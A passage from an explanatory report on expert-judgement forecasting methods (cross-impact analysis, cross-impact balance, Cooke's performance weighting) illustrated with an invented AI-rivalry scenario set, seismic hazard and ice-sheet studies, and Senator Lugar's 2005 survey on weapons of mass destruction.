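Gordon's own illustration, on the future of the chemical industry, breaks this rule. It gives a 15 per cent chance that the use of plastics expands sixfold and a 20 per cent chance that governments intervene more in innovation. The expansion in plastics would raise the chance of intervention to 30 per cent, but intervention would lower the chance of the expansion to 10 per cent. The chance of both is therefore 4.5 per cent when calculated from the first effect and 2 per cent when calculated from the second. These probabilities cannot all be correct, because if one event makes another more likely, the second must also make the first more likely.

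The two answers do make sense as statements about causes, though. More plastics create demand for regulation, and regulation presumably holds plastics back. People asked "If this happens, what is the new probability of that?" naturally think about causes, whereas the rules of probability concern how often events occur together. An expert on AI might believe that an arms race makes a treaty more likely and that a treaty makes an arms race less likely. A computer program that treats both answers as ordinary conditional probabilities will register a contradiction, even though the expert has made no mistake.

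This confusion probably explains much of the trouble with early matrices. Mitchell and Tydeman complained that Gordon and Hayward's procedure did not ensure that pairs of answers obeyed the rules of probability. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) sets out the conditions that a set of probabilities must meet to be admissible. Jackson and Lawton also had misgivings about how analysts were then using the method, and they derived limits on the chance that several events happen together, which could replace the random runs.

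Even estimates that pass a check of every pair can be inconsistent as a set. Suppose three events each have a 50 per cent chance and an expert says no two of them can happen together. The estimates for any two events are consistent, because each event can occur in a different half of the possible futures, but all three events would need 150 per cent of those futures.

#### Odds and the order of events

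The later version that Gordon describes fixes some of these faults. It works with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a large lead raises the chance of an attack from 5 to 15 per cent, the odds rise from about 0.053 to about 0.176, so the lead multiplies them by about 3.4. The absence of a lead multiplies the odds by about 0.49, which lowers the chance to 2.5 per cent. An influence can now greatly change the chance of an unlikely event, and the absence of an event also has an effect.

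The random order still causes a problem. To test the effect of government intervention in the chemical example, Gordon set its probability to 100 per cent and ran the matrix again. The chance of declining returns on conventional research rose from 20 to 29 per cent, even though the matrix listed it as 40 per cent if governments intervened.

The random order probably causes this error. In about half the runs, the computer processes the intervention after it has already determined whether returns decline, so the intervention can't affect that outcome. The result is about halfway between 20 and 40. The other seven results in Gordon's two tests are also within about a percentage point of their own halfway points. A minister who relied on this test would expect a rise of 9 points, although the underlying judgements implied 20. Analysts can avoid the error by having the computer process the assumed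 event first.

### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance is a form of cross-impact analysis that doesn't use probabilities. It starts from a few factors, called descriptors, such as relations between countries, and a few possible conditions, called states, for each. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes how experts judge whether each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The analyst then looks for combinations in which the other states support each chosen state at least as much as they support any alternative to it.

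The three invented futures can be described with three descriptors:

- **Lead:** *one* developer or country is far ahead, or *several* are near parity.
- **Relations:** countries have a verified *treaty* or live in open *rivalry*.
- **Decision time:** leaders have a *long* or a *short* time to decide in a crisis.

Future A is one–rivalry–short, Future B is several–rivalry–short and Future C is several–treaty–long. An invented panel agrees on the following scores. Each row shows how strongly a state pushes towards the states named at the top.

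| If this holds | One | Several | Treaty | Rivalry | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead: one | | | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Lead: several | | | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Relations: treaty | −1 | +1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Relations: rivalry | +1 | −1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Time: long | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Time: short | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | | |

The panel thinks that a single leader has little reason to sign a treaty, but can safely wait in a crisis. A treaty gives leaders more time to decide because inspectors would notice a threatening build-up early. Rivalry makes a single leader more likely because governments spend heavily on their strongest developers and guard their secrets. Decision time has no direct effect on who leads.

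To test Future A, the analyst adds up the scores in the rows for its three states, *one*, *rivalry* and *short*. *Rivalry* gives *one* a score of +1 and *several* −1. *One* and *short* each give *treaty* −1, for a total of −2, while *rivalry* gets +2. For decision time, *one* adds 1 to *long* but *rivalry* subtracts 2, which leaves *long* at −1 and *short* at +1. All three states in Future A score higher than their alternatives, so the combination is internally consistent.

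In this matrix the two states of each descriptor always have opposite scores. A state therefore has enough support if its own total is not negative. The totals for all eight combinations are:

| Combination | Lead | Relations | Time | Supports itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, treaty, long | −1 | 0 | +3 | No |
| One, treaty, short | −1 | −2 | −3 | No |
| One, rivalry, long | +1 | 0 | −1 | No |
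| One, rivalry, short (Future A) | +1 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Several, treaty, long (Future C) | +1 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Several, treaty, short | +1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Several, rivalry, long | −1 | −2 | −3 | No |
| Several, rivalry, short (Future B) | −1 | 0 | +3 | No |

Future B fails because rivalry pushes towards a single leader, so several rivals would not stay near parity for long. A panel that had simply chosen three plausible stories might have missed this.

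The general rule is short. Let *z* be a scenario and *z*ᵢ the state that descriptor *i* has in it. If *C*(*z*ᵢ, *l*) is the score that this state gives to state *l* of descriptor *j*, the total for *l* is:

*θ*(*j*, *l*) = Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ, *l*), summed over every descriptor *i* other than *j*

The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario. Weimer-Jehle calls a scenario that passes only because of a tie "marginal".

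Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations. Only two are consistent. Either everyone is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree while the other three disagree. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion although neither influences the other directly. Experts can easily miss this kind of indirect link when they consider one pair at a time.

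Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the result as a set of possible stable futures. "Stable" here means only that the parts of a future support each other. Future A is stable in this sense, yet most of the seven invented experts thought it would make nuclear crises more dangerous. Its stability makes it worse, because a bad future that supports itself is harder to escape than one that would fall apart.

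#### Where the other combinations lead

An analyst can also start from an inconsistent combination and repeatedly switch its unsupported states to better-supported ones, which Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Future B turns into Future A in one step, because *several* is its only unsupported state. The combination of a single leader, a treaty and long decision times turns into Future C.

The outcome can depend on how many unsupported states the analyst switches at a time. If all of them switch at once, one–treaty–short and several–rivalry–long turn into each other endlessly. If only the least supported state switches each time, one–treaty–short ends in Future C and several–rivalry–long ends in Future A. Weimer-Jehle points out that every version of the procedure finds the same consistent scenarios, but that versions can differ in how many starting points lead to each scenario and in whether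 they produce cycles. It would therefore be risky to judge how likely a future is by the number of starting points that lead to it.

#### Changing a single judgement

The panel assumed that rivalry pushes towards a single leader, but it could plausibly do the opposite, since rivals may steal each other's methods, copy each other's products and spend heavily to catch up. If rivalry's scores are instead −1 for *one* and +1 for *several*, Future A drops out because nothing supports its single leader. Future B replaces it, but survives only by a tie. Its relations total is 0 because several near-equal rivals push towards a treaty exactly as strongly as short decision times push away from one. Future C still survives.

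If rivalry has no effect on the lead, all three futures pass. A panel that is unsure about this influence therefore cannot use the matrix to decide whether to prepare for A or B, even if it is confident about all the other influences.

Other judgements matter much less. Short decision times might frighten governments into a treaty instead of making one harder to reach. If the effect of *short* on *treaty* is scored +1 instead of −1, Futures A and C are still the only survivors, although A now passes by a tie. These two changes are equally large but only one of them alters the list, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

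Experts should not settle the crucial score by averaging. If half the panel says +1 and half says −1, the average is 0 and all three futures pass, although no single expert's scores would allow that. Running the matrix separately for each view would show that A and C pass under one half's scores, and B and C under the other's.

### Testing climate scenarios

Climate scenarios also involve many connected factors. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published emissions scenarios built around four storylines, each combining assumptions about population, economic growth and energy use. Researchers used them for years to estimate how much the world might warm.

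Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler used cross-impact balance to test these storylines in 2012 and found that the four varied widely in internal consistency. They also ranked a very large number of other combinations by computer and found that the official set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The second result is more useful because it gives planners a family of consistent futures that nobody had written a story about, whereas a storyline's low score may only reflect a doubtful entry in the matrix.

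The same could happen with AI. People who write scenarios tend to choose ones that are easy to tell apart, as with Futures A, B and C. Those three futures leave out five combinations of the three descriptors, which are easy to check. Ten descriptors with three states each give 59,049 combinations, too many to check without a computer. Morphological analysis can shorten such a list by removing contradictory combinations, but cross-impact balance also weighs influences between descriptors that don't amount to contradictions.

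### Sudden shocks and uncertain influences

A consistent scenario is an equilibrium, but the basic method does not show what happens when something disturbs it. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, extends cross-impact balance to a series of periods and tests four kinds of disturbance. Some runs apply a strong shock in a single period. Others change the whole matrix to represent a different kind of world, with shocks to match. A third set draws the influence scores at random to reflect uncertainty about them, and a fourth has only ordinary random disturbances, for comparison. The paper's example, on cutting carbon emissions, uses data from expert panels simulated by AI systems.

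Ross also measures how well a scenario supports itself. For each descriptor, the analyst subtracts the best alternative's total from the current state's total. The lowest result is the scenario's margin. Under the original scores, Futures A and C both have a margin of 2, because the weakest state in each scores +1 and its best alternative scores −1. Future B has a margin of −2.

Suppose a military crisis hits Future C for one period, adding 3 points to *short* and taking 3 from *long*. Decision times become short, but the treaty survives on a tied score. Once the crisis ends, the treaty makes decision times long again, and Future C recovers.

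A shock of the same size to relations has a lasting effect. The score for *treaty* falls from +2 to −1 and the score for *rivalry* rises from −2 to +1, so the treaty collapses. Rivalry then shortens decision times and pushes towards a single leader. The three states of Future A support each other, so the treaty does not return when the shock ends. A government that believed these scores would spend more on protecting the treaty than on speeding up its crisis communications, because leaders would regain lost decision time without help.

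Random draws account for uncertainty about how rivalry affects the lead. If the computer uses +1 in 60 per cent of the draws and −1 in 40 per cent, Future A is consistent in 60 per cent of the matrices and Future B in 40 per cent. These percentages do not measure how probable either future is. Future C, for example, is consistent in all of the matrices but is not certain to happen. Ross similarly warns that the shares in such results are frequencies across runs, and describes the method as structured expert judgement for exploring futures and stress-testing plans. In Ross's view, the method cannot support presenting its results as a validated forecast.

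### Consistency and the probability of disaster

A scenario can be consistent but very unlikely because the world would have to change a great deal to reach it. In the invented example, Future C has as large a margin as Future A, but rivals may never agree to a treaty. An inconsistent scenario can still happen and last for years, long enough for a war to start. In Future B, for example, near parity could last for years while one country slowly pulls ahead.

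This makes the method risky for anyone who wants to avoid underestimating a danger. An analyst who looked only at consistent scenarios would drop Future B and any wars that might begin in it. As Ross notes, critics in risk assessment also object that the consistency rule can leave very few scenarios or none. For example, if one descriptor is always pushed to match another, and the other is always pushed to differ from it, no combination of the two is consistent.

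Risk analysts have responded by bringing probabilities back. In an approach published in 2022, experts can make several kinds of statement about probabilities and about how events depend on each other. Each statement limits the probabilities of the possible scenarios, and the analyst calculates the lowest and highest overall risk within these limits. Work from 2024 builds on this and expresses each influence as the factor by which one event changes the probability of another.

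The example of the invented expert on data centres shows what this adds. If an analyst knows only that a large lead is 20 per cent likely and an attack 5 per cent likely, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent. If the expert adds that a lead would at least double the chance of an attack, the chance of an attack given a lead is at least 10 per cent, so the chance of both is between 2 and 5 per cent. The expert has narrowed the range without having to invent an exact figure for the lead's effect. A cautious planner would use 5 per cent.

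The drawback is that experts must again estimate the probabilities of events with no precedent. Scores from −3 to +3 are easier to give, but a government can't use them to work out whether a disaster has a 1 or a 20 per cent chance. Researchers need probabilities to compare the danger of an attack with the cost of preventing it, though scores may be enough to identify which futures would trap the countries in them.

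### The number of judgements

Every version of cross-impact analysis requires experts to make many judgements. With *n* events there are *n*² − *n* influences to judge, because each event can affect all the others. Gordon places most studies between ten events, which require 90 judgements, and forty, which require 1,560. He remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Cross-impact balance requires even more judgements for the same number of factors, because experts score each pair of states. Ten factors with three states each require 810 scores.

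Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a matrix with more than 1,800 scores. The matrix covers the state of the world in 2040, including types of political system and the international order, so it deals with both domestic and international stability. After 18 months of preparation, the team produced the scores in spring 2025 from data, scientific studies and other expert knowledge. At one minute per score, a single expert would need over 30 hours to fill in such a matrix. Dividing the work between experts would save time, but each would judge only part of the system.

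This burden may help explain why analysts use the method so little. Panula-Ontto considers it poorly understood and rarely used, and suggests that unclear documentation and a lack of practical software are partly responsible. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend Delphi to AI companies but only "encourage" them to use cross-impact analysis.

Organisers can reduce the work by finding out which judgements most affect the results. Gordon advises changing an uncertain estimate, running the matrix again and putting more effort into that estimate if the results differ greatly. In the invented example, a quick first matrix would be enough to show that the experts should spend their time on whether rivalry concentrates or spreads a lead in AI. They could study how fast rivals have caught up with past breakthroughs and exchange their reasons in a Delphi round before scoring that influence again.

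## Earthquakes at nuclear plants and melting ice sheets: how weighting experts changes the answer

Delphi panels and cross-impact matrices usually give every expert equal weight, which matters when people act on the results. Expert estimates of earthquake hazard have helped set the design rules for US nuclear plants, and coastal planners need estimates of how much sea level will rise as ice sheets melt. In both fields, the results have depended heavily on whose answers the analysts counted and how they combined them.

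### Two earthquake hazards for the same plants

A seismic hazard study estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level. Large earthquakes are rare in the central and eastern United States, so analysts can't rely on counting past ones. In the 1980s, two groups turned to experts: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds. The NRC later noted significant differences among the experts within each study and between the two studies' mean hazard estimates.

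The studies had much in common, including some of the same experts. They differed mainly in how they handled uncertainty, for example about how shaking weakens with distance. In a seismic hazard standard, the US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) noted that EPRI selected three models of this weakening after a workshop, whereas Livermore used the input of several experts. DOE thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty. It also recorded concern about the model that Livermore's expert 5 had chosen. Analysts calculated Livermore's hazards both with all five ground-motion experts and with only four.

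An invented case shows how much one expert can matter. Five experts estimate the yearly chance that shaking will exceed what a plant can withstand. Four say 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 100,000, and the fifth says 90 in 100,000.

| Rule for combining | All five experts | Without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Median | 3 | 2.5 |

The fifth expert's estimate makes the mean eight times larger, but the mean may still be the right rule. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of such shaking is 20 in 100,000, and a regulator who used the median would ignore a one-in-five chance of a serious danger. The question is whether the fifth expert deserves a fifth of the weight.

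Regulators had to settle this because, according to EPRI's *Assessment of a Performance-Based Approach for Determining Seismic Ground Motions* (2005), the rules for new plants relied on hazard results for 29 sites, published in 1989 and 1994. The NRC, DOE and EPRI therefore sponsored a joint Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, NRC's *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), acknowledged that disagreement among experts had led to disagreement about the shaking a plant should be built to withstand.

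The committee defined four levels of study, each more complex and costly than the one below. It made someone responsible for representing the range of views among informed specialists, including those outside the panel, rather than prescribing a formula for averaging. At the highest level, a facilitator leads experts who question each other's models before giving their own assessments. This questioning uncovers the reasons behind an outlying estimate, which a Delphi round that returns only medians and quartiles cannot do.

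The former rivals later built a single model of where earthquakes start. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes it as the result of a four-year effort by EPRI, DOE and the NRC, replacing models in use since the late 1980s. A shared model removes the problem of having two official answers. But the shaking that matters most is so rare that decades may pass before anyone can tell whether the shared answer is better than either of the old ones.

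### Cooke's test for experts

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke tested how well experts judged their own uncertainty and weighted them by the results, instead of asking them to talk until equal weights seemed fair. His method, which he called the Classical Model, is the best-known form of performance weighting.

The organiser mixes the questions of interest with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't. One seed question for glaciologists asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre. For each question, an expert gives three numbers:

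- a 5th percentile, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below;
- a 50th percentile, or median;
- a 95th percentile, which the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

These numbers create four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5 per cent of the true values in the lowest interval, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Let *p* stand for these expected shares and *s* for the actual ones. The gap between them is:

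*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ × ln(*s*ₖ ÷ *p*ₖ), summed over the four intervals *k*

An empty interval adds nothing to the gap. The analyst multiplies the gap by twice the number of seed questions, *N*, and compares the result to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

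Suppose two invented experts, X and Y, answer ten seed questions:

| | Lowest | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest | 2*N* × *I* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert X | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert Y | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

For X, the sum has two equal outer terms and two equal inner terms:

*I* = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45) = 0.75

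Twenty times this is 15.0. X claimed to be 90 per cent sure of each range, but six of the ten true values fell outside. X was overconfident, as a calibrated expert would do as badly only about twice in a thousand such tests. One true value fell outside Y's ranges, which is about what a calibrated expert should expect.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest span that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, then extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this span that interval *k* covers, the score for the question is:

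Σ *p*ₖ × ln(*p*ₖ ÷ *r*ₖ)

The expert's information score is the average of their scores on the individual questions. On a span from 0 to 100, percentile estimates of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and halving the range to 40, 50 and 60 roughly doubles the score to 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If expert X always gives the narrower of those two sets of percentiles and expert Y the wider, the product is about 0.002 for X and about 0.38 for Y. Y receives 99.5 per cent of the weight, even though X's answers were twice as informative. Cooke intended calibration to count for much more than informativeness.

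The cutoff discourages experts from gaming the scores by stating ranges they don't believe. In the usual version, the analyst tries successive cutoffs, scores each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the best combined score. This often leaves only one or two of the experts with any weight.

The analyst then averages the experts' whole probability distributions, which can give a different result from averaging their percentiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90 per cent ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but which both consider very unlikely. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*,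 tested percentile averaging on 33 panels. In 18 of them, the result had a calibration score below 0.05.

### The first ice-sheet panel

Greenland and Antarctica hold enough ice to raise the sea by about 65 metres, but how quickly they will lose it is hard to predict with computer models. In 2010, Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading specialists to judge the speed of this loss, as described in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013). Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012.

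The panel's median estimate under Cooke's weights was that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 84 cm. This median was well above the estimate the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2007.

The repeat produced very similar distributions overall, although the upper limit for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year. The experts said they had not looked back at their first answers, so the similarity is good evidence that the panel's opinion was stable, but not that it was correct.

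Bamber and Aspinall asked experts how likely it was that the recent ice loss reflected a long-term trend rather than natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the mean answer was about 60 per cent in both 2010 and 2012. With performance weights, it was 34 per cent in 2010 and 50 per cent in 2012. In 2010, a minister could therefore have heard that the loss was probably part of a long-term trend or that it probably wasn't, depending on how the same 14 experts were weighted.

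Those weights depended on only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall said they would have liked more. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 34 per cent chance of at least one surprise in four independent questions. One surprise reduces the best possible score from 0.84 to 0.48 or less, so luck could move a lot of weight between experts.

In a follow-up with nine experts, equal weights gave a median sea-level rise of 58 cm and a 95th percentile of 112 cm for warming of 3°C by 2100. Performance weights, which kept only two of the nine experts, gave 31 and 72 cm.

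### A larger panel with sixteen seed questions

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with 22 experts and 16 seed questions. Thirteen experts met in Washington in January 2018 and nine near London a month later. The organisers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline.

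The remaining 20 were all active researchers in the field, yet their calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. Fourteen scored below 0.05. The organisers gave weight to the eight who scored above 0.01, and two of these together received 58 per cent of the weight.

Bamber and colleagues (2019) reported that the ice sheets would add a median of 26 cm to sea level by 2100 under 2°C of warming, with a 95th percentile of 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 cm. Including glaciers and the expansion of warmer water raised the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above 2 metres, and the researchers advised planners to consider rises of that size.

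The table below compares ways of combining the same answers. Its figures exclude about 8 cm that the published figures include for ice loss continuing at the 2000 to 2010 rate.

| Combination | 2°C: median and 95th percentile | 5°C: median and 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | 18 and 73 cm | 43 and 170 cm |
| Same eight, equal weights | 17 and 75 cm | 46 and 179 cm |
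| Two experts, performance weights, links ignored | 24 and 64 cm | 51 and 130 cm |
| All 20, equal weights, links ignored | 31 and 78 cm | 81 and 177 cm |

The top two rows can be compared, as can the bottom two, but the bottom two do not account for the links between melting processes. Among the eight experts who passed the test, the exact weights hardly mattered. Using only the best two experts instead of all 20 lowered the median for 5°C by 30 cm. For a coastal planner, then, the choice of which experts to exclude probably mattered more than how the rest were weighted.

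Experts also judged the links between outcomes, much as in cross-impact analysis. For example, they estimated the chance of extreme surface melting if the flow of ice into the sea was extreme. Accounting for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15 per cent, because a bad outcome in one place made others more likely.

One expert's misunderstanding distorts the combined result more when that expert has a large weight. During the London workshop, the organisers noticed that the term "discharge" was ambiguous. Ice that already rests below sea level displaces water, so losing it raises the sea by less than its full volume. Four experts, including one with a large weight, had reported the full volume, and the organisers had to correct the heavily weighted expert's answers for Antarctica. Expert 5 had caused a similar problem for Livermore, even with only an equal share of the weight.

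Comparing the two workshops gave a partial check. For 5°C of warming, the best-scoring American combination had a median of 48 cm and the European one 42 cm, although their 95th percentiles were further apart, at 157 and 198 cm. In the 1990s, European authorities had required a stricter test for a study of nuclear accidents, in which separate teams recruited their own experts, and the results again largely agreed. Most organisers can't afford separate teams, and it will take decades to find out whether the ice-sheet experts were right.

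### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 2008 Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights across 45 studies, and performance weights scored better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that the comparison favored performance weights, because it used the same seed questions that had set the weights and judged the results by the same product of calibration and information.

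Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions other than the seed questions used to set the weights, and whether the scoring rewards honesty on each question. He believed that performance weights had no significant advantage beyond the seed questions.

Most questions of interest take decades to resolve, so true tests are scarce. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. With ten seeds, they can use eight to set the weights and two to test them, and can make this split in 45 ways. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies completed since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions in total. Performance weights had the higher average score in 42 of the studies.

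Performance weights came out ahead in that result because their ranges were narrower, even though their average calibration score on the held-back questions was slightly worse than that of equal weights, 0.43 against 0.54. A business that pays for every extra metre of sea wall may accept worse calibration in return for narrower ranges, but a government trying not to underestimate the chance of nuclear war might well prefer equal weights.

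The tests also support the method in general more than any particular set of weights. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible combinations of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

In another test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether experts differ in skill or merely have good and bad days. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose answers were a random mixture of those from real panel members. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts evidently do have lasting differences in skill, though Cooke and colleagues estimated that luck alone might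 explain the scores in about a fifth of panels.

Asking experts for ranges also improved the best guesses. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights and took the median, and 1.65 times as large as when they used performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from combining full distributions, which needs no seed questions.

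#### When one surprise counts many times

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent. If one unexpected event affects several answers, the score penalises a good expert repeatedly for the same event. In simulations by Calleo (2026), reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the usual score put up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05, when only 5 per cent should score that low.

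Calleo re-examined 45 published studies, in which 75 per cent of experts had scored below 0.05. One of the studies was about political violence, a subject much closer to AI and stability than melting ice sheets are. Its 21 seed questions covered topics such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight world regions in 2016. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and the standard procedure gave one of them 98 per cent of the weight.

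Because a single wave of violence could affect many regions, the 21 questions carried only about as much information as 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the best expert's score to 0.047, though the figure depended on assumptions about how the questions were linked. The other experts still scored poorly. So the panel was overconfident, but the evidence for this was weaker than the original scores suggested.

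Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

Calleo's correction made the scores more accurate but did not improve forecasts. In simulations with new questions, performance weights without an optimised cutoff clearly beat equal weights. Optimised weights, which gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, gained little or nothing. This fits the ice-sheet results, where excluding the worst performers had a large effect and fine distinctions among the rest had very little.

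Equal weights are still defensible. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. That is probably reason enough to keep equal weights when there are only four seed questions, or twenty that all depend on one event.

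### Seed questions for AI and stability

Ratings from −5 to +5 have no true values to be checked against, so Cooke's method cannot test them. To use it, an organiser has to ask about quantities, and few of the important ones will be known soon. For example, an organiser cannot wait for several AI-related nuclear crises to happen before judging which experts understand them.

There are plausible substitutes. On AI, experts could estimate how many months a particular rival will take to match a result the leading developer has just announced. This bears on Futures A and B, which differ in how far ahead the leader is. On arms races, they could estimate how many missile tests a state will announce in the next six months, or how much its next defence budget will change. On domestic stability, they could estimate the number of coup attempts or violent protests.

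Crisis stability is harder. Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to think of each question as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice, and then look for related experiments that somebody has already done. An organiser could run a war game with 40 teams and ask the panel how many struck first, or draw questions from unpublished archive material on past false alarms. Neither would be ideal, because players in a game don't risk their own cities, and early-warning systems have changed since the Cold War.

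Experts can't look up the answers to seed questions about the near future, but analysts can't calculate the weights until those answers are known. Analysts can score questions about the past immediately, but they need to supervise the experts, since an AI system could find many published figures in seconds.

A single surprise that affects several seed questions would be a particular danger. Suppose five of an expert's ten seed questions concern AI progress over the next six months, and one unexpected breakthrough puts all five true values above the expert's 95th percentiles. Even if the other five fall in the middle intervals, two below the median and three above, the calibration score is only about 0.0006, so the expert loses almost all influence for missing one event. An organiser should spread the seed questions across unrelated subjects and periods, and check whether leaving out one group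 changes the weights.

The largest gap is between the seed questions and the judgement the experts are asked to make. Someone may predict missile tests very well and still not know how a frightened leader would react to a rival's lead in AI. Picking superforecasters, who have done well in scored contests, also selects for accuracy but leaves the same gap.

The seven invented ratings of Future A's effect on crisis stability have a mean of −2 when all experts are weighted equally. If performance on seed questions gave expert 5 a weight of 60 per cent and expert 7 the other 40, the mean would be +1.8, and a lone AI leader would seem to make crises safer. If the same weights went to experts 1 and 3, the mean would be −4.4. Before accepting either result, a government would need to know why skill at the seed questions should carry over to judging effects on crisis stability.

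## Expert panels on nuclear war and attacks with weapons of mass destruction

Seed questions need answers that will be known soon, and almost no questions about nuclear war meet that requirement. Panels have forecast it anyway. The forecast period of one American survey from 2005 has ended without any of the attacks it covered, so we can work out how much can be learned from a series of years without an attack. A larger study from 2024 examined what would make a nuclear catastrophe more or less likely, which is close to the question of what affects crisis stability.

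### Senator Lugar's survey

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, wanted governments to do more to stop the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 his team put 21 questions to 132 specialists whom he or his staff knew, and 85 answered. This was a survey with a single round, so it lacked Delphi's feedback. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed it for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight of the questions asked for the chance of an attack:

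| Attack | Within 5 years: median and mean | Within 10 years: median and mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by anyone, anywhere | 10% and 16.4% | 20% and 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% and 19.7% | 20% and 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% and 20.1% | 15% and 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% and 27.1% | 40% and 39.8% |

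The answers behind these figures varied widely. For a nuclear attack, they ranged from 0 to 100 per cent over both periods. About 13 of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question gave a figure in the fifties, but only one chose the forties and one the sixties. Booker and colleagues infer that many answered 50. Some of them may have meant "I have no idea" rather than that an attack was as likely as not, but both count as 50 in a mean.

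The nuclear answers are at least consistent with each other. A constant risk of 16.4 per cent every five years would give 30 per cent over ten years, close to the mean answer of 29.2 per cent. For dirty bombs, the same calculation gives 47 per cent, against a mean answer of 39.8 per cent, so respondents either expected the risk to fall or hadn't compared their two answers.

Lugar's report also put the combined risk of an attack as high as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. One possible source is the medians, if the four kinds of attack are independent. For five years, the chance of at least one is then:

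1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 0.48

The same calculation for ten years gives 67 per cent. If Lugar's staff calculated the totals this way, the totals are probably too high, even taking the panel's judgements as given. A breakdown in controls on dangerous materials would make several kinds of attack more likely at once, and if attacks tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than if they occur independently.

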